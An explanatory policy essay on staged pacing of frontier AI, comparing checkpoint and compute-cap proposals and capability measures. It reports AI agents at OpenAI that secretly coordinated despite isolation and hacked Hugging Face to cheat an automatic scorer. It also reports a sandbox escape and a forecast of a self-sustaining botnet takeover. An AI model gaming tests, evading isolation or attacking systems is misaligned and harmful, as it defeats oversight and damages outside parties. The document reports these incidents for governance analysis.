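# Staged pacing of frontier AI development and how it could be verified

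## What staged pacing is and how it came to be proposed

Staged pacing is a way of controlling how fast artificial intelligence advances. A company may train, use or release a more capable AI model only after a set time has passed or after it clears a safety checkpoint, where it must show that stated safety conditions hold. The scheme applies to frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. In practice it would bind a small group of companies, made up of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few others in the United States, and their competitors in China. The idea is older than 2026, but that year the companies' own leaders took it up, and OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their own training.

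### Where a checkpoint could sit

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the fairly settled order in which developers build a frontier model. After preparing the data, the developer pretrains the model on billions or trillions of examples, from which a language model learns to predict text. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model that contains a great deal of knowledge but is not yet much use as an assistant. Post-training turns it into one. Much of this phase is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Developers alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them. They then build the model into a product, adding filters, a chat window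 and software that lets it act as an agent, using tools and working through long tasks by itself. The company's own staff may use the model for some time before the public does, which is called internal deployment. Release to customers comes last, though developers keep updating the model afterwards without repeating the pretraining.

A checkpoint could go before any of these steps, and its position determines what evidence a developer can present. Before pretraining there is no model to test, so the developer can point only to the previous model's behaviour, small trial runs and the state of its own security. Anthropic delayed its next model at this point in November 2026, putting off pretraining by at least six weeks. Partway through post-training there is a model to examine. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt in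 August to reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to deploy. The company also put its largest planned run on hold until smaller ones supplied more evidence of good behaviour. A checkpoint before internal deployment would stop the company's own researchers from using a finished model, or perhaps only from using it to build its successor. The familiar kind of checkpoint comes before release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the White House in early August that it would delay releasing Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities.

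No single checkpoint covers all of a model's development and use. The stages overlap, and much of the recent gain in capability has come from post-training and from letting models reason for longer before they answer, so a company barred from starting a new pretraining run can still improve its existing base model. If the only checkpoint is at release, the company can use an unreleased model internally for months. Outsiders would struggle to notice this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies internal deployment as one of the areas where public knowledge is most limited.

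### Pacing, pausing and halting

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified capability. A government or company could control that timing in many ways, such as limiting the computing power that goes to research, banning the use of the newest models to build the next ones, or setting a ceiling on assessed risk. Pacing is staged when each step up in capability has its own condition or waiting time.

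A halt only stops further progress, while staged pacing also needs a way to approve further steps once developers have made them suitably safe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, calls the first "red-lighting" and the second "green-lighting" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He expects green-lighting to make an international scheme much harder to design, because somebody has to evaluate the models, and that may mean sharing algorithms that each country would rather keep to itself.

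The best-known call for something like a halt came in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, gathered signatures for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The Center for AI Safety counted five Nobel laureates among the signatories. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific agreement that the work could proceed safely, and public support for it. This could be read as a single checkpoint, but the signatories didn't name anyone to judge when those conditions had been met. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

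Temporary pauses fall somewhere in between, and people use the terms loosely. Lifland and colleagues treat a pause as the simplest form of pacing, a stopgap until rules exist that let training resume. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, distinguishes the two. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The second essay also announced the six-week delay, which a forum post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reported as a pause. Both descriptions are fair, because Anthropic stopped one activity for one model while the rest of its work continued, whereas Amodei rejects stopping development as a whole. According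 to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, sees pacing as labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, however long that takes.

One long pause and several short ones differ partly in when the extra time falls. Suppose a company releases a more capable model every four months. A single six-month pause would delay every later model by six months, and the company would have only today's model to study during the pause. Adding two months before each new model would also delay the third one by six months, but the company could study the first new model for two of those months and the second for another two. (These figures are invented and assume that no other work continues in parallel.) Carlsmith's basic case for restraint follows this pattern: safety work takes time, and developers need enough time at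 each stage to make the next stage safe.

### The 2023 letter and the companies' promises

The first widely noticed demand for a pause came on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the companies would not act. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols for outside specialists to audit. The signatories did not want to stop all AI research, and the Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) repeated this within days. OpenAI had earlier said that it might "at some point" be important to get independent review before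 training future systems and to limit the growth of computing power for new models, and the signatories said that point had come.

So the main elements of staged pacing had been set out by 2023. The signatories lacked a test for when development could resume and the consent of the people who would have to stop. By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures, but no leading company had paused, and Time noted that the industry's most powerful figures had not signed.

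The companies offered conditional promises instead. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December. Both had an "if-then" form, in which a model reaching a certain dangerous capability would require the company to have certain safeguards in place before going further. This is staged pacing by a single company, which sets its own conditions and judges for itself whether it has met them. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, Axios reported. The company's June essay explains the underlying worry that a slowdown which merely lets the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe". A promise of this kind is easy to keep while the dangerous capability is years away.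 It becomes hard to keep at about the time it starts to restrict what the company can do, and a company acting alone then has a reasonable argument for dropping it.

### What changed in 2026

One change was that AI models began to do more of the research. Recursive self-improvement means the use of AI models to build more capable successors, at the extreme with no human involvement. Anthropic disclosed in June that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Lines of code measure quantity, not quality, and Anthropic itself thinks the eightfold figure overstates the gain in productivity. A better measure of the trend is a test that Anthropic gives each new model, which has to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. The speed-up rose from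 roughly threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

However, that test fixes the goal in advance, and the models were weaker at choosing goals. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models for a better next step. Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64% of the time. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. This is good evidence that AI was speeding up AI research by mid-2026, but rather weak evidence that it could run the research alone. The speedup alone may be enough to justify pacing. If the time between models shrinks while testing, review and legislation take as long as before, safety work falls behind even if no one intends it.

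This was the stated reason for the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. They warned that AI capabilities might soon advance too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,224 a day later, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Unlike in 2023, the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text. The signatories were still a small minority of staff. One tally that Mowshowitz reproduces, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, puts them at 9.8% of employees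 at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind combined.

The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown, so people with very different views could sign. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed while saying he did not know whether or when slower development would be necessary. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, thinks humanity must coordinate a slowdown to survive. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that phrases such as "emerging risks" let readers think of today's security problems when many signatories had extinction in mind. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is ambiguous and thinks the ambiguity was necessary to get the signatures. He is probably right, but the letter therefore shows wide agreement on developing the ability to slow down and very little on when to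 use it.

An event that the letter does not mention dominated its reception. On 21 July, a week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during testing. OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had worked out a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack without anyone telling them to. They were trying to cheat on a test of hacking skill, often because their own task was impossible, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the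 automatic scorer worked. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, concentrated on about a week of activity, and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the very long transcripts.

The incident matters for pacing largely because of its timing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release, so a checkpoint before release would not have applied to it. An OpenAI team had also seen agents using an improvised message board in late May, about six weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta had also acknowledged that some of their models hacked real systems during testing.

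It is less clear that the incident calls for slower development rather than more careful development at the same speed. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, but had not run it on these tests. In a retrospective analysis, OpenAI found that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and surrounding software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. On this evidence, OpenAI knew of useful precautions but had not applied them everywhere. But applying them meant stopping training for two weeks and accepting what it called significant cost and delay. A company in a close race tends to put off such interruptions, and a required checkpoint would remove that option.

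OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", as did the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September. The lawmakers thought coordinated pacing was likely the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Amodei said the incident and the acceleration of AI research had convinced him. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable but no better behaved swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The investigation neither supports nor refutes this forecast.

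Amodei also explained why he had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023. He wrote that the question then was what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of the day could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment (whether they reliably do what their developers intend) was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that matter, and researchers can learn from them. He believes that even an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

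This argument is persuasive for technical research, and safety researchers can also get more done in a month now that they have capable agents working for them. But the 2023 signatories also wanted time to establish regulators, auditors and a way to track large pools of computing power, which could have been done without a model capable of deception. Anthropic's June essay says that arms-control treaties took decades to build verification and trust, and that "We don't have that long." By then, three years that might have gone into building such institutions had passed.

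Another objection concerns who is proposing pacing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence while trying to raise the industry's standards by example, and that this draws others into competing on both. The companies usually reply that none of them can stop alone, which Axios describes as a prisoner's dilemma (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). By the end of November, Amodei had put forward principles for legislation that included pacing, and OpenAI had published a proposal of its own.

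## The parts of a pacing rule and how the main proposals fill them in

By the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, OpenAI's leaders and the AI Futures Project had each published a plan for pacing. The plans are hard to compare as written, so this section breaks a pacing rule into five parts. The first is the trigger, such as a test result or the start of a training run. The others are the activity the rule restricts, the condition or length of time that lifts the restriction, who checks whether the company is complying, and what happens if it is not.

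Anthropic's six-week delay has only some of these parts. It restricts one activity, pretraining the next model. Nothing outside the company triggered it, and Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that there had been no security incident and no credible concern about one. Anthropic wanted time to improve alignment and to secure its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. It would wait longer if needed. Anthropic set the delay and decides when it ends, which is reasonable for a voluntary first step but gives a competitor little to rely on.

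The fifth part covers two events. A company may honestly fail a checkpoint, in which case it has to fix the problem and try again, or it may break the rule, for instance by training a model in secret. The 2026 proposals are much clearer about honest failure than about cheating.

### Conditional rules, input restrictions and safeguards

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project published a classification of pacing proposals on 10 November. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) first separates conditional from unconditional pacing. An unconditional rule always applies the same restriction at the same strength. Lifland's example caps capabilities research, meaning work that makes models more capable, at 10% of a company's computing power, or compute. A conditional rule applies only when something triggers it, such as a risk assessment or a capability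 threshold, so one company may have to slow down while another carries on. Between the two is what Lifland calls quasi-conditional pacing, where the strength of the restriction changes in response to general observations that nobody has specified in advance.

The other distinction concerns what the company must do. An input restriction limits what goes into capabilities research, such as compute or the help of the newest AI models. A required safeguard makes the work safer. One example is a ban on "neuralese", which is reasoning that a model does in internal numbers instead of words people could read. Larsen and Dean (2026) point out in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a safeguard can also slow a company down if it makes the research less efficient.

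A pacing rule can combine its parts in any way. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes a conditional input restriction. Policymakers would first specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move compute and talent to other work, such as serving customers and building applications. IFP prefers this "if-then" form because slowing AI also delays new medicines and economic growth, so a slowdown needs a specific reason.

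Lifland argues that rules about safeguards need input restrictions as well. Suppose a law requires every developer to monitor its models' reasoning, and one developer doesn't. For the law to affect pace, that developer must stop something, perhaps all training runs above a certain size. An inspector then has to confirm that none of the company's data centres is running one, so a rule that appears to concern only safeguards depends on somebody being able to see what the chips are doing. The argument seems right for any rule meant to control timing. A government could fine the developer instead, but a company that can afford the fine could continue at full speed.

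Whether to wait for a condition is more contested. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, describes a conditional rule with most of the five parts filled in. A company that wants to deploy a model must argue convincingly that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. Outside auditors judge the argument, and if they find it unconvincing, the company halts development until it has dealt with their concerns. Westover argues against relying on this rule because the company could develop at full speed until its models are close to dangerous, then find that it cannot stop in time. Westover also argues that thieves could steal the company's algorithms even if it never deployed a dangerous model, and that other companies and countries have little reason to believe a promise to stop later. Slowing down now is more credible because it requires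 a sacrifice that shows the company means it.

These objections are strong against a rule triggered only by deployment, but weaker against one with an earlier trigger, such as the start of training, or a condition that includes the company's security. Westover wants to keep risk assessment, but to start pacing before anyone has a reliable method for assessing risk. A weakness of an unconditional rule is that it imposes the same burden whether the next model is dangerous or harmless.

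Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, divides the proposals into input limits, safety gates and speed limits. Input limits are the same as Lifland's input restrictions, and safety gates are the same as checkpoints. A speed limit allows only a set amount of progress at a time. Leicht would use all three in sequence. He also separates pacing from safety legislation, because someone could oppose every safety requirement and still want slower progress so that legislators and network defenders can keep up. Amodei combines the two in one package.

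### Amodei's three steps and five principles

Amodei's September essay proposes three steps toward a pacing rule. First, each frontier company embeds outside evaluators in its offices and gives them ongoing, employee-level access so that they can verify its commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally and has since started. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", though some forms of this coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Third, they seek coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible, while export controls on China stay in place. The steps need not happen strictly in order, but it makes sense to start with the evaluators because a promise to slow down is hard to rely on if nobody can verify it.

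The November essay turns the second step into an early outline of US legislation with five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, covering alignment, monitoring and security, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
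4. A "speed limit" prevents full recursive self-improvement, the extreme case with no human involvement.
5. The law paces the frontier itself.

The first three are mostly safety legislation in Leicht's sense. They could slow a company down only if someone acts on what the assessments and tests find. Amodei wants the government to be able to use a defined administrative process to block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.

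In his fourth principle, Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree. Companies have used AI models for years to write data-filtering code and to speed up the arithmetic on their chips, and he sees no reason to forbid that. But he thinks no company should attempt the other extreme, a fully autonomous loop. To draw a line between the two, he proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which nobody could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially.

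The waiting period is a clever way to avoid a difficult definition, but it doesn't quite match the danger Amodei describes. He defines that danger by how little humans are involved, whereas the waiting period depends on how new the model is. A company could leave its research entirely to a model that has completed the 90-day wait. The loop could then still run without people, though only about four times a year, even if training took no time.

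The phrase "significantly greater" also needs a numerical threshold. If a developer improves its model a little every week, no single version may count as significantly better than the last, and the waiting period might never begin. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the proposal's effect by assuming that the wait applies to every incremental improvement. He calls this assumption generous, and it makes the rule much stricter than the one Amodei wrote.

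Lifland reports that Amodei's pacing rule would hold back a model's training or use if it passed a set level of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This conditional rule is a safety gate, and it gives companies a direct reason to invest in safety, because they need safety improvements to get permission for the next model. But someone would have to decide how much improvement each level of capability requires, and Lifland expects contested judgement calls about blocking models under any procedure. He still supports giving the government the power to block them, because he trusts companies even less to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

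Amodei also wants ordinary liability to continue alongside the new law. Mowshowitz quotes him saying that compliance should not protect a company from being sued, and that states should be free to go further than the federal government in most areas. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but courts usually apply it after the harm has happened.

### OpenAI's evolving limits

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all frontier companies adopt two principles. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and the second is that progress past each capability threshold should require "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place" (Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). The limits could loosen as safety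 methods improve and as people's own abilities grow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). As the common measure, Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and they would tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

In Lifland's terms this is conditional pacing with required safeguards. Unusually, it compares AI with people. Amodei's threshold depends on how dangerous a model is given the precautions around it, while Altman and Brockman also worry about AI that is under control now but too far ahead of people for them to keep controlling it. They leave it to society to decide how large the gap may become. Perplexity alone does not measure that gap, so somebody would have to work out which perplexity score corresponds to which margin over human ability.

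Much of the rule is missing, so nobody could apply it yet. Constantin notes that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it or what would happen to one that didn't. Neither principle includes a date. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so OpenAI clearly does not intend a permanent ceiling. But a limit that moves can still stop a company until the condition for moving it is met, so Downes goes too far in concluding that the rule is a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

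An incident can also trigger a pause, without any capability threshold. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running software safely. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and gives this as a reason for shared rules, since cautious companies otherwise fall behind.

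### The AI Futures Project's caps and waiting periods

The AI Futures Project has published several rules, and its numbers change between them. Lifland and colleagues offered four options in August, to be adopted roughly in order of difficulty:

1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models.
2. Minimum shares of compute for other uses, for example 70% for running models for customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company publishes.
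3. A rule that companies may use only older models for capabilities research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. A ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, with independent assessors judging each company.

They advised picking only one of the second and third options. They thought the fourth was probably ideal, but hard to carry out competently and easy for a malicious government to abuse.

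Together, the two minimum shares in the second option leave at most 5% of compute for capabilities research and everything else. A minimum for safety research alone might not slow capabilities research, because the company could take the compute from serving customers instead. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of this choice, finds that taking the compute from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, while taking it from capabilities research delays them and gives safety knowledge more time to build up.

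Gan's simulations also suggest that slowing capabilities research adds very little safety, which would count against caps, but this result depends on two assumptions. In a scenario where full-speed development is assumed to carry a 75% chance of catastrophe, shifting compute from customers to early safety research cuts that chance to 51%. The best rule tested that also cut capabilities research came within one percentage point of that figure. But the simulated regulator must meet a deadline for every new capability, which limits how much delay any rule can produce. The simulations also assume a rate at which added compute improves safety, and nobody knows the real rate.

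By November the group had moved to a direct compute cap. Larsen and Dean propose that companies first disclose how they use their compute, with an independent auditor checking, and then shift it away from capabilities research. In their illustrative company, that research uses 64% of compute, so a 15% cap would cut it by more than three quarters. The cap covers any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This makes it harder to relabel capabilities research as safety work, but it also discourages some useful safety work.

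A cap can limit capabilities research to a share of a company's compute or to a fixed amount. Under a 15% share cap, a company that doubles its compute can do twice as much capabilities research. Westover instead suggests a fixed limit, either zero or 10% of what the company was spending on compute at the end of 2026.

A waiting period restricts a different input, the labour of the newest AI models. In the forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), Lifland and Romeo Dean judged compute caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, but said they might well change their minds. Politics aside, they would now use both, because a cap slows research immediately and the benefits of a waiting period come later. Westover's stopgap also allows for both, with a six-month wait.

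These are all meant to buy time. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is far shorter than that, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown could be enough, although Amodei does not say so outright. This disagreement explains a good deal about the two sets of rules. If a year or two of careful work is enough, it makes sense to let each model proceed once its safeguards are ready. If the work takes a decade, a company will keep reaching checkpoints it cannot honestly pass, and there will be enormous pressure to let it through anyway.

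### The rules side by side

"Blank" in the table marks a part that a working rule would need and that the proposal leaves unfilled.

| Rule | Trigger | Restriction | What lifts it | Who checks | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: waiting period | A frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities"; margin blank | Using that model to improve future frontier models | 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides | Embedded evaluators | Ordinary liability for any harm |
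| Amodei: capability thresholds | Reaching a threshold; levels blank | Training or deployment | Matching gains in safety and security; standard blank | Government agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Government can block the model |
| OpenAI: evolving limits | Passing a threshold, perhaps in perplexity; number blank | Further progress; stage of development blank | Showing sufficient safeguards; standard and timetable blank | Blank | Blank |
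| Larsen and Dean: compute cap | None needed; applies continuously | Share of compute for capabilities research, for example 15% | Blank; a more durable policy should replace it | Independent auditor | Public disclosure; legal penalty blank |
| Lifland and colleagues: older models only | A model finishes training | Using that model for capabilities research | About nine months | Auditors with access to compute records | Penalty blank |

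Rules based on a fixed time period or a percentage are the most complete, because they use a number in place of a judgement about safety. The conditional rules leave blank the parts that require that judgement. Being more complete does not by itself make a rule better, because writing down a figure such as fifteen per cent does not show that it is the right amount of slowing.

### One model under three sets of rules

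A hypothetical company plans to pretrain a model from 1 January to 1 March 2027 and post-train it until 1 April. It wants to start using the model to develop its successor that same day and to release the model to customers on 1 May.

Under Amodei's principles, the company assesses the risks before it starts, and the government could stop it at that point. The company makes a second assessment before using the model internally on 1 April. If the model has crossed a capability threshold and the safeguards have not kept up, the company goes no further. Otherwise, staff may use the model for most purposes, but they may not use it to improve its successor until 31 May if the wait is 60 days, or 30 June if it is 90. The release on 1 May can go ahead if the model has passed its tests. Customers may include a rival AI company. Amodei's wording restricts what anyone may do with the model, so it also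 covers the rival's use of it for its own research during the wait, but a checker inside the developer's offices would not see that use.

The OpenAI proposal would probably stop the same model at the end of pretraining, on 1 March, when the company can measure the model's perplexity. It could also stop the model before 1 January if regulators accepted a forecast of its perplexity. If the model were over the limit, the company would first have to show that people can still monitor it. For now there is no limit and nobody to receive the evidence, so the company would stop only if it chose to.

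The AI Futures cap slows training throughout instead of stopping it at a single point. If the company normally gives 64% of its compute to capabilities research and spends all of that on this model, three months of training would take nearly thirteen months at 15%. The model would be ready in late January 2028 instead of on 1 April 2027. This shows how restrictive the cap is but isn't a forecast, because in reality the company would buy more chips or train a smaller model. With a nine-month waiting period instead of the cap, training would finish on 1 April 2027, and the company could first use the model for capabilities research on 1 January 2028.

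The cap delays the next model, and the waiting period keeps the newest one out of capabilities research for a while, but neither would stop the company from releasing a dangerous model on the day it was ready. A company with most of its compute reserved for customers might even be keener to release it. Somebody still has to examine the model before it is released to the public.

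## Choosing the measure that marks a stage

Amodei and OpenAI both want a company to stop when its model reaches a capability threshold, but neither has given a number. Setting one requires first deciding what to measure.

A good measure would have four properties. It would give higher readings to models with more dangerous abilities. It would be available before the danger arrives, preferably before the developer has finished the model. It would mean the same thing at every company, because otherwise a common limit would be stricter for some than for others. And it would be hard to game. Companies normally want their models to score well, but a company close to a limit would want its newest model to look weak.

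### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the words and pieces of words it trains on). A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer knows this figure before training starts, it is roughly comparable across developers, and it is hard to conceal because a company would have to hide a large number of chips.

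Legislators have therefore used training compute to define frontier models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 of what Anthropic disclosed in early December. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, revealed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often far less. Some of the models below that threshold had advanced the frontier.

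Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, attributes this to better algorithms. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in any single run. Companies still need enormous amounts of compute to run experiments, generate training data and do reinforcement learning, but the compute used in one run is now a poor guide to what the model can do.

Since June, Anthropic has asked legislators to lower the threshold to 10²⁵. That would cover today's models, but the new threshold would probably soon be too high as well. If, for illustration, the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a tenfold cut would offset only about two years of that decline. Each further cut would also bring in smaller developers whose models are far from the frontier. Compute remains a reasonable way to decide which companies a law applies to, but it is too crude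 to mark stages of development within a company.

### Tests of the finished model

The obvious alternative is to test what a model can do. Any single benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) covers a narrow skill and soon becomes too easy, so the research group Epoch AI combines many of them into one capability scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI. Its method, described in the explanatory notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, is item response theory, which comes from educational testing. In a simple version, each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D, and the expected score is 1/(1 + e^−(C−D)). A model is expected to score 50% if its capability equals the difficulty, 73% if it is one unit higher, and 88% if it is two units higher. Statisticians then look for the values of C and D that best fit all the known scores. The models don't all need to have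 taken the same tests, which helps when comparing models from different companies.

The same formula explains why benchmarks stop distinguishing between strong models. A model whose capability is four units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 98%, and another unit of capability adds only about one percentage point. OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. An index can remain useful as long as someone keeps supplying harder tests, but its scores for the strongest models depend on the few tests those models still fail.

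A limit also needs a stable scale, and the scale depends on who builds it. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Epoch AI's index gives GPT-6 Astra 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads with 167 to Astra's 164. A regulator worried about AI speeding up AI research might well care more about the software figure. Anthropic has its own version of the index, the AECI, on which Fable 5.1 scores 174.6. Fable 5.1 would therefore exceed a limit of 170 on Anthropic's version but not on Epoch AI's.

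Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a similar problem when using benchmark scores to estimate how fast the price of AI was falling at constant quality. Excluding benchmarks with signs of contamination, where test material may have leaked into training data, barely changed the ranking of models. But it changed the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, which is large relative to the main estimate of 0.73. Rankings are enough for a customer choosing a model, but setting a fixed limit also requires accurate distances between models.

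The scores also carry ordinary statistical uncertainty. Epoch AI put Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. That is about seven points, slightly more than the gap between OpenAI's o1 and o3 on Anthropic's version. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a revision that gives better-justified ranges, but a law would still have to specify whether the middle or the top of the range counts.

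Task length is easier to understand. METR's "50% time horizon" is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5 the figure was 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein. A legislator could understand a rule about models that can do a week's work alone. But horizons lengthen very quickly. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from seven months to about three and a half. At that rate, horizons would grow from Opus 4.5's level to more than 50 hours in a year, and measuring them would require many tasks that take people weeks. METR describes the abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

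These tests can also reflect what developers have been training for. Epoch AI found that growth in the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in time horizons by 40% that October. An index based on another test, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models taking that test get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. This bias would be harmless if the dangerous abilities were among those that developers train hardest, but nobody can assume that they are.

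The bigger drawback for pacing is that the ECI and the time horizon can be measured only after a model has been through post-training, so neither can help decide whether to begin pretraining.

### What pretraining loss measures

Pretraining loss is available much earlier, and it measures how badly a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Someone gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". If that was 25%, the loss for this token is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. If the model had been certain and right, the loss would have been zero. The pretraining loss is the average over every token in a test text:

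loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

where N is the number of tokens. Perplexity is e^loss. A loss of 1.39 gives a perplexity of 4, which means the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. News reports often call the loss itself "perplexity", but it is the logarithm of perplexity.

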